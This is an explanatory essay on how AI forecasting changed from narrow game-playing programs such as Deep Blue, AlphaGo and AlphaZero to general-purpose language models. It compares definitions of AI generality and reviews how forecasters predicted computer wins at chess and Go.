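# From game-playing programs to general-purpose language models: what changed in AI forecasting, and whether generality came as a jump

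## Game-playing programs and language models: how each works

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Until about 2020, forecasters mostly followed single tasks, such as chess, Go and recognizing objects in photographs. Each task had its own programs and its own record of progress. A trained system that performs one task, or a small fixed family of tasks, is called a narrow system. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ended this separation of tasks because one trained model can answer questions, translate, write code and discuss chess without being rebuilt for each one. Such a model is called a general-purpose model.

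This raises two questions. How did the change affect forecasting, once a forecast no longer concerned one task with one trend line? And did breadth, the range of tasks a system performs at a given level, arrive as a jump or build up gradually? The answers depend on how the systems work, and the chess machine of 1997 is the easiest place to start.

### Deep Blue

In 1997 Deep Blue, a computer that IBM built to play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. It combined a search procedure, which looked ahead through moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which gave a score to each position where the search stopped. People wrote the evaluation function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a design that strong chess programs shared for decades. Experts pick the features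 of a position that matter (material, king safety, pawn structure and so on) and engineers tune a weight for each, partly by hand and partly automatically. The score is a weighted sum:

v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here each φ measures one feature and each w sets how much that feature counts.

The program works backwards from these scores to the current position, assuming that it will choose the move leading to the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the move leading to the lowest. Alpha-beta pruning skips any line that can't affect the choice. The chess knowledge is in the features, the weights and dozens of search refinements, so an engineer who wanted a Go program would have had to rewrite most of it.

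### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

This approach was hard to apply to Go. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). That gives very roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, compared with 10¹²³ in chess. Many researchers also thought a usable evaluation function for Go was out of reach.

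AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, used neural networks instead of hand-written scoring. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, again called weights. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, a method called gradient descent.

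DeepMind first trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server. The network gave a probability to every legal move in a position. On positions it had not trained on, its top choice matched the human expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. DeepMind then trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, which means learning from a score instead of from correct answers. The copy played against older versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Finally, DeepMind trained a "value network" to predict the winner, using another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

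During a match, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used these networks. It explored one line of play at a time, choosing at each step the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result so far of the lines through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The search therefore began with moves the policy network rated as probable and shifted to others if the results were poor. At the end of each line, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout of the rest of the game. The policy network trained on human games worked better inside the search than its self-taught copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suppose that this is because people choose a more varied set of promising moves.

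AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, a feat that people in the field had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero did without the human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list the other simplifications: one network in place of two, only the stones on the board as input, and no playouts. The network starts with random weights and produces both a set of move probabilities p and a forecast v of the result. The search, guided by the network, produces its own move probabilities π, which are usually better than p. The program plays on to the end and records the result z. Training then lowers the quantity

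l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The middle term, a sum over the moves a, penalises the network for differing from the search's choices, and the last term penalises large weights θ. A better network improves the search, which then provides better targets for the next round of training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, after three days of training and 4.9 million games, their program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

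AlphaZero, from December 2017, is the same procedure with the Go-specific tricks removed. DeepMind ran it on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with the same network design and nearly the same settings. The chess run took 9 hours and 44 million games of self-play, the shogi run 12 hours and the Go run 34. The hardware included 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the games. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, the shogi engine Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses, and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second where Stockfish examined 70 million, so it relied more than Stockfish did on evaluating each position well.

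*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a system can be both general and strong. That is true of the training procedure, but the procedure produced three narrow systems, since Silver and colleagues trained "a separate instance" for each game. The chess network can't play Go at all, because it takes an 8 × 8 board as input and Go is played on a 19 × 19 one.

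### How a language model works

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The network learns to produce these probabilities in pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers gather an enormous collection of text, including web pages, books and computer code. Given the start of a passage, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares them with the actual next token. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. It is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats across the whole collection. The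 middle term of AlphaGo Zero's formula is the same sort of penalty, with moves in place of tokens.

The text contains many examples of translation and chess, though nothing in this procedure is specific to either. After "1. e4 e5 2." in the record of a chess game, the next token is very often "Nf3". After "the French for the chess bishop is", it is probably "fou". A network reduces its penalty by predicting both correctly, and it has to use the same set of weights for both.

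GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. They stay fixed once training ends, and they hold everything the model retains from its training text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports that GPT-3's pre-training ran over 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Developers choose the size of the model and the amount of text before training starts, so they know roughly how much compute a run will need long before they know what the model will be able to do.

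GPT-3 also showed on a large scale that a user could give such a model a new task without retraining it. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with an English word alone, the model continues with the French translation. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the examples have no effect on the next conversation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared three forms of in-context learning: "zero-shot", with only an instruction; "one-shot", with a single example; and "few-shot", with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so most of its ability on this test did not depend on examples. Across 42 benchmarks (fixed sets of test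 tasks with a scoring rule), few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores. GPT-3 sometimes matched or beat the best systems trained specially for a task, though it struggled with some tasks even when given examples.

In-context learning was a puzzle because pre-training never explicitly teaches a model to learn from examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that the ability comes from training on coherent documents. To predict the next word well, a model must infer what kind of document it is processing, and it can infer the task shared by a list of worked examples in the same way. They built a small artificial dataset on which two different network designs showed in-context learning and some of its quirks, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples. If they are right, the examples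 may do more to identify a task than to teach it, but results from such a simple dataset are only suggestive about a model the size of GPT-3.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question by writing five more questions. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. In the years before GPT-3, researchers typically fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each task, which again produced a collection of narrow systems. Developers of later models fine-tune one model on many kinds of requests and good replies, then add reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, which are scored by human raters, by a second model trained to imitate the raters, or by an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, much as it did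 with AlphaGo's winning moves.

### One request, two systems

Take a user who has a chess position and types: "Explain this position, then translate the explanation into French."

| | AlphaZero, chess version | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts as input | An 8 × 8 board, encoded as 119 layers of numbers | Text, and in many current models images |
| Can output | Probabilities over 4,672 possible moves, and one number for the expected result | Text of any kind |
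| Result of the request | A strong move and a score | An explanation in English, then one in French |
| To add a task | New encodings, new rules and a new training run | Usually a new instruction |

AlphaZero has no way to take the request as input. The user could enter the position by hand, and AlphaZero would return a move and a score showing that White is better, say 0.4 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). It would not explain either, because the reasons are spread across its weights and search. To get the translation, an engineer would have to start over with different inputs, outputs and data, and could keep little beyond gradient descent.

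The user can get the translation from the language model by adding one more clause to the request, but the explanation may be poor. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the exact rules of chess, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. A language model working on its own has no such safeguard and may describe a bishop that isn't on the board. Its flexibility is also limited by the kinds of input it accepts and output it produces. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, one of the leading models of late 2026, accepts text and images but produces only text. It would need new engineering to steer a robot arm directly, or at least another program to turn its text into movements.

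### From 1997 to late 2026

- 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess.
- October 2015 and March 2016: AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, then Lee Sedol.
- October 2017: DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero, which learns Go without human games.
- December 2017: AlphaZero applies one training procedure to chess, shogi and Go.
- 2019: OpenAI's GPT-2 gives an early sign that one language model can do several tasks with no change to its weights.
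- May 2020: GPT-3 demonstrates in-context learning across dozens of benchmarks.
- November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
- September 2026: OpenAI begins to roll out GPT-6 Astra. It claims that the model meaningfully approximates "artificial general intelligence", as Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reports.
- November 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google follows with Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th.

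The November models rank differently on different tests. The firm Artificial Analysis combines several evaluations into one index. Gemini 4 Carbon led it with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Fable 5.2 then took first place with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports this without an independent check. Anthropic has delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards first, HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports.

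## What it means for a system to be general

People have called both AlphaZero and GPT-3 general, but for different reasons. The word covers at least four properties:

- General method: one training procedure works on many tasks, even if each run produces a system that does only one. AlphaZero's procedure is an example, and DeepMind later adapted it to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices.
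- Breadth: one trained system performs many tasks with the same weights, as GPT-3 does.
- Competence across tasks: the system also performs those tasks well.
- Learning efficiency: the system picks up new tasks from little practice.

A system can do well on many tasks and still be slow to learn new ones. For example, a student who has memorised the answers to fifty past exams will do well on all fifty, but may be slow to learn a fifty-first subject. People who disagree about whether language models are general often have different properties in mind, so it helps to know what each published definition measures.

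### Chollet's definition: learning efficiency

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a definition that developers couldn't satisfy just by adding training data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of a program with a lookup table that stores game situations and a good action for each. In a new situation, the program copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough data, it could play any video game well, but it would have almost no ability to handle anything else.

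He therefore defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to three things. Priors are the useful information the system has before it starts on a task. Experience is the useful new information it gets from practice. Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice.

The formal version measures information by the length of computer programs. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s|r) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it can use r. Call the shortest program that does the task well enough S, the shortest program that would have done best in practice B, and the system before training A. Then:

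Generalization difficulty: GD = H(S|B, A) / H(S)

Priors: P = [H(S) − H(S|A)] / H(S)

Experience, E, adds up how much the data from each training step shortens the program still needed to produce S, again divided by H(S). Intelligence is then an average over the tasks in the chosen scope:

I = average of [ω · θ · Σ p · GD / (P + E)]

θ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on solving it. The sum runs over every course of practice that gets the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p.

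Suppose two systems reach the same level on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 0.9. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first system and 0.5/1.0 = 0.5 for the second, so the first scores twice as high because it needed less experience.

Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly, because no general procedure finds the length of the shortest program. Chollet offered a set of visual puzzles called ARC as a practical test. The definition still helps in deciding what to score. For games, Chollet treats the training procedure as the "intelligent system" and the finished network as a "skill program" that it produces. An intelligence score for AlphaZero would therefore apply to its training procedure rather than its chess network, and the 44 million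 practice games would lower that score by making E large.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Chollet himself doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. A user who needs a translation also has little reason to care how many examples the model needed to learn French.

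### Levels of AGI: breadth and competence on separate axes

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies systems by what they can do rather than how they do it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at human level across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. The paper's grid has six levels of performance and two columns for generality. The "narrow" column is for systems that handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the "general" column is for those that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

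| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | – |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | IBM's Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
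| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaZero | None |

A system must meet a level's threshold on most tasks to reach that level in the general column. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote some kinds of text better than many adults but counted only as "emerging".

The grid shows why AlphaZero can be far ahead of ChatGPT on one axis and far behind on the other. But its generality axis has only two positions, so there is no obvious place for a system that performs several hundred tasks but can't do most office work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this yes-or-no treatment in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change by adding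 a "broad" column between narrow and general for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains.

### The Hendrycks definition: ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a more specific standard. An AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

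| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving novel problems) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (learning and keeping new information) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling facts without inventing any) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
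| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues use one educated person as the standard for generality, so a system doesn't need the combined expertise of every profession. They also leave out physical skills and economic value.

The most common objection is to the total score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage would still get 9 points from the two domains, and asks whether something that can't retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with a measure that penalises imbalance between domains, on which GPT-5 scores about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia,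 and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

A high score also may not show that a system can handle new tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, notes that breadth here means coverage across the domains and doesn't require transfer to new conditions. The on-the-spot reasoning domain does include novel problems, but it provides only a tenth of the points.

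### Effort, average performance and the law

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, measure generality by how much work it takes to get a computer to do something new. Their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* describes a "ladder of generality" on which each rung reduces that work. Machines built for a single calculation are near the bottom. Programmable computers need only new software for a new task, and machine learning lets people supply examples instead of writing rules. Pre-trained models need fewer examples for each task. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions often needs only a sentence or two.

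The ladder is a poor measure of how well the system performs the new task, but it does show whether users and employers need an engineer, which they notice quickly.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to stop using intelligence as a yardstick and measure performance over many tasks. Their basic definition is an average:

E(M) = expected value of f(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

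The score f(t), from 0 to 1, measures how well model M does on task t. The "task environment" Q is the set of possible tasks and how often each comes up. Dhar and colleagues argue that testing on n tasks from the same environment tightens the statistical guarantee about unseen, related tasks by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks would give a guarantee about ten times tighter than one task.

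How general a system is depends heavily on Q, the tasks used to measure it. If Q contains only board games, a program that plays them all is highly general, but the same program scores close to zero if Q is a typical week of office work. The definition doesn't specify Q, so two people can apply it correctly and still disagree about how general a system is.

Dhar and colleagues also say that an average isn't enough, because two models with the same average may fail on different tasks, one on the easiest and the other on the hardest. They add a second measure, Γ = 1/S, where S is the spread of a model's successes across levels of difficulty. A small spread means that the model succeeds on easy tasks and then fails consistently as tasks get harder. But a more capable model can get a lower Γ. If a model always succeeds up to difficulty a and always fails beyond it, their formula gives S² = a³/12,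 so doubling a makes Γ about 2.8 times lower. Γ measures how regular a model's successes are, and is only informative alongside the average.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its provider puts it on the market. Developers must also be able to build the model into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

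Defining a general model by its "significant generality" is close to circular, so the European Commission published guidelines in 2025 with a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, would meet both conditions. Compute is easy to count, but it measures the resources used to train a model and is only a rough indicator of what the model can do.

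Another official source, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), uses the term more broadly. It includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks in biology. A biologist may find that reasonable, but AlphaFold 3 can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

### Five hard cases

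AlphaZero is the simplest case because its method is general and each trained network is narrow. The next four are harder to classify.

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns to predict what matters for play, such as rewards and the likely winner, and searches using those predictions instead of built-in rules of the games. The same procedure worked on chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari video games, but DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game.

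Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, is a single network with about 1.2 billion weights that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted data from these tasks, mostly recordings of specialist systems at work, into tokens and trained the network to predict them. On more than 450 of 604 tasks, Gato reached at least half the specialist's score. This breadth is impressive if half the specialist's score is good enough, but much less so if the standard is full expert performance.

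A router is a program that receives a request and passes it to one of many specialists, such as a chess engine, a translator or a tax calculator. A language model that calls a chess engine does most tasks itself, but when a user asks for the best move, it sends the position to the engine and reports the answer.

Morris and colleagues classified AlphaZero themselves. The other entries below apply each definition's wording to the case, and several are open to dispute.

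| | AlphaZero | MuZero | Gato | Router | Language model with chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Low: needs millions of games | Low, but starts with fewer priors | No credit for breadth alone | No credit: it learns nothing | Credit for learning new tasks, none for the engine's chess |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman, narrow | Narrow | Unclear | Narrow, because it can't learn new skills | General, at "emerging" or higher |
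| Hendrycks and colleagues | Near 0% | Near 0% | Low | Points for each ability its specialists cover | The language model's own score |
| Ladder of generality | Low: new rules and a new training run | Slightly higher: a new training run | Middle: new demonstrations | Low: a new specialist | High: a new instruction |
| Dhar and colleagues, with Q as everyday computer work | Near 0 | Near 0 | Low | High if the specialists cover the work | High |
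| EU AI Act | No | No | No | No, if every specialist is narrow | Yes |

The definitions agree most about AlphaZero and MuZero, if they are applied to the trained networks. Gato performs many tasks with one set of weights, but most of those tasks are games and simulated robot control, so it is unclear whether they amount to the "wide range" that Morris and colleagues require. Gato fails under the AI Act because DeepMind built it for research and didn't sell it. Its training also took only about 4 × 10²¹ operations, estimated at six operations per weight per token.

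The definitions disagree most about the router. If it had a thousand good specialists, a user might not be able to tell it from a general-purpose model, and its average performance could be excellent. But someone had to build a specialist for every skill, so under Chollet's definition the router gets no credit for learning them. Adding another task would require building another specialist. The router also doesn't qualify as a general-purpose AI *system* under the Act, because it isn't based on a general-purpose AI *model*. It also struggles with tasks that combine skills. "Explain this chess position, then translate the explanation into French" needs a specialist in explaining chess and some way to pass its output to the translator.

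Bengio and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a system that combines several models of different sizes with web access and other software. Choosing among those models is routing, but the models are themselves general-purpose, so the router objection is much weaker here.

Morris and colleagues judge a system by its results, so by their standard the language model with a chess engine plays superhuman chess. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such help. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength or an outside tool hides a weakness, such as a search engine that makes up for a model's unreliable memory. A chess engine could hide weak reasoning in the same way. But people use tools too, and accountants are not considered less competent for using calculators. It is sensible to report both the model's result without the engine and the system's result with it. A forecast that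 "a language model will beat the best chess engine" needs to state whether the model can use an engine.

### Do general-purpose models differ in kind from Go engines?

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, argues that pre-trained models turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The argument depends on four premises, and some are better supported than others.

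One is that earlier systems learned to do one thing well. This is true of trained game-playing networks, AlphaZero's included.

Another premise is that pre-trained models do things nobody explicitly trained them to do. GPT-3's translation fits this description if "explicitly" means "deliberately", but a model can still have seen thousands of examples of a task in its training text when nobody set out to teach it that task. The premise is weaker still for later models, because they were fine-tuned on many kinds of requests.

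The argument also depends on knowledge transferring "seamlessly across applications and to novel situations", which is its most important premise and the one with the least support in the article. The article's example is a sentence about a trophy that wouldn't fit into a suitcase "because it was too small". Earlier versions of ChatGPT took "it" to mean the trophy, and later versions correctly chose the suitcase. That is progress, but the trophy sentence is one of the best-known examples in its field. A later model could have got it right because it had better common sense or because it had already seen the answer, and we can't tell which from this one example.

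Neither Chollet nor Narayanan and Kapoor describe the move from one task to an open-ended range of tasks as a difference in kind. Chollet treats general intelligence as a spectrum, and Narayanan and Kapoor place language models on the latest rungs of a ladder that people have been climbing since the first computers. Enough gradual progress can still matter as much as a difference in kind. For someone adding a task, writing a sentence instead of training a model is a very big change.

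Critics reject the conclusion on two grounds. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, calls "general purpose" a misleading marketing term. He argues that a language model gives *some* response to any prompt, but judging whether the response is useful requires knowledge of the subject, and the response is often a platitude or a fabrication. He classifies language models, like Go programs, as "domain-specific" AI.

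Rehak is right that answering every request is different from performing every task, and companies do have a motive to blur the two. His classification is less convincing because its only other category is AI with abstract thought, consciousness and emotions, so it doesn't cover a system that is broad but unreliable. He also accepts that language models could be useful for entertainment, art, programming help and writing spam. Those are several distinct tasks for one trained model, and AlphaZero's chess network can't do any of them. So "general-purpose" is a fair description of a language model's breadth, as long as readers don't take it to imply competence.

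The other criticism is that wide coverage, the breadth a system gets from training on examples of each kind of task, isn't generality. In *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance*, Erik J. Larson writes, "Broader imitation is not deeper generality." The article was published by Mind Matters, which belongs to the Discovery Institute, a group that campaigns for the view that humans are exceptional. Larson argues that every AI system is narrow because it turns a problem into a fixed representation and runs a fixed procedure on it. But every computer program does that, including any program that might one day be an AGI. The argument would rule out general AI on any computer, so it can't show that language models in particular are narrow.

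Chollet argues that even when researchers add more tasks to a benchmark, developers can train for them because they know the tasks in advance. A model that does well on a hundred such tasks may have a hundred separate skills and no special ability to learn another. His lookup table example shows that a system can, in principle, score high on known tasks without much generalization.

This is a serious objection to inferring learning efficiency from breadth. It is much weaker against the claim that language models are broad, since a skill learned from examples is still a skill. It also doesn't show that language models work like Chollet's table. He wrote in 2019 that the evidence pointed that way for the neural networks of the time, but left open that later methods might generalize better. To find out, researchers have to test models on kinds of tasks that neither the models nor their developers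 have seen, or leave one kind of task out of training and check whether the model can still do it.

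## What a win at chess or Go could tell a forecaster

Before language models, no system could do enough different things for anyone to test its breadth. People who wanted to know when general AI would arrive looked for one task that could stand in for intelligence as a whole, and for decades that task was chess. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

- It takes intelligence to play chess well.
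- Chess programs improve at a steady rate.
- So the year in which the trend reaches the best human players is roughly the year in which machines become intelligent.

The best-known claim about what success at chess would show comes from *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, but it took forty.

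Deep Blue's win in 1997 exposed a weakness in Newell, Shaw and Simon's reasoning. A person needs intelligence to play chess well because a person can't examine millions of positions a second. Deep Blue could, so it needed much less of the intelligence they had in mind. The computer scientist John McCarthy similarly argued that chess programs capture some human chess-playing abilities but rely on the limited number of moves worth exploring at each turn. After the match, Deep Blue could still only play chess. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the year of Kasparov's defeat would have learned very little about when a machine would be able to translate a letter.

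Many people then applied the argument to Go, where fast search had failed and good play seemed to depend on something closer to human judgment.

### Extrapolating a rating

Whatever a win means, a forecaster can try to estimate when it will come, and games are unusually convenient for this because players have ratings. The Elo system gives each player a number and converts the gap between two players into an expected result:

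P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and P is the share of the points that the player should win on average. Draws are very rare in Go, so P is almost the same as the probability of winning a game. P is 50% when the ratings are equal, 76% with a lead of 200 rating points, 91% with 400 and 99% with 800.

Before the match with Lee Sedol, a contributor to the Go forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* rated Fan Hui at 2,900, Lee at 3,500 and AlphaGo, based on DeepMind's chart, at about 3,100. A rating 400 points below Lee's gave AlphaGo a 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, chance of winning a single game. If the games were independent, its chance of winning at least three out of five was about 0.7%. It won four. The most likely explanation is that the 3,100 rating was out of date, because it described the program of October 2015 and DeepMind had five months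 to improve it.

A forecaster can estimate when a program will match the champion by dividing the remaining gap in Elo points by the yearly gain. A program that is 400 points behind and gains 50 points a year should draw level in eight years. This assumes a steady yearly gain, and there is a reason to expect one. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) points out that in the AlphaGo team's tests, exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear growth in Elo. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades, so a program that made good use of them could gain a similar number of points each year.

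computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* tracks the leading programs from 1989 by their games against people of known strength. Many of those games had a handicap, meaning the weaker side started with extra stones on the board. At the end of 1997, for instance, the program Handtalk started with 11 extra stones against each of three Taiwanese trainee professionals and beat two of them, which put it at about 6-kyu, a middling amateur rank.

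From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors barely helped Go programs. Monte Carlo tree search changed that from 2006, and neural networks brought further gains from late 2014. The results also come from very different machines. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. A trend line through all these results can't separate the effect of better programs from that of more computing power.

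### How surprising was AlphaGo?

Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, knew of no rigorous survey behind the common claim that experts thought a win at Go was a decade away, and the individual forecasts he collected varied widely. Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) attributes roughly that view to most AI researchers. The table adds a forecast from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

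| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | When computers would beat the best players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Trend | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, designer of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | Judgment | In about a decade |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | Trend of about one amateur rank a year | In about a decade |
| Michael Bowling, who works on poker programs | 2015 | Judgment | Within five years |

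Yamashita and Bostrom both extrapolated a trend, but their predicted dates are about nine years apart. Brundage mentions a slowdown in the years before AlphaGo that would probably have made Yamashita's date later if he had extrapolated again in early 2015. Progress then sped up. Facebook's program darkforest gained two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of the program Zen climbed higher still, both using neural networks. A forecaster's date therefore depended heavily on which years the extrapolation included.

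Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates, has a better record of what a crowd believed. Its question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that the forecast rose from 30% before the Fan Hui match to 90% after it. But AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, before the question opened. The forecast rose when forecasters heard about the match, which DeepMind kept quiet until 27 January 2016.

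A jump from 30% to 90% is a real surprise, but a 30% chance for 2016 alone did not mean a win was "a decade away". If the chance had stayed at 30% in each later year, the chance of a win within five years would have been 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. However, a win against any professional counted for this question, and Fan Hui was far below the world's best.

Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts thought Lee Sedol might still beat AlphaGo. On the day before the match, the crowds on Metaculus and on a similar site, Good Judgment Open, both gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance. One Good Judgment Open user said 10% rather than 1% only because they suspected Lee hadn't seen AlphaGo's practice games. The final forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) was 98%, but the question stayed open until AlphaGo had won the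 first two games, so that figure isn't evidence of foresight.

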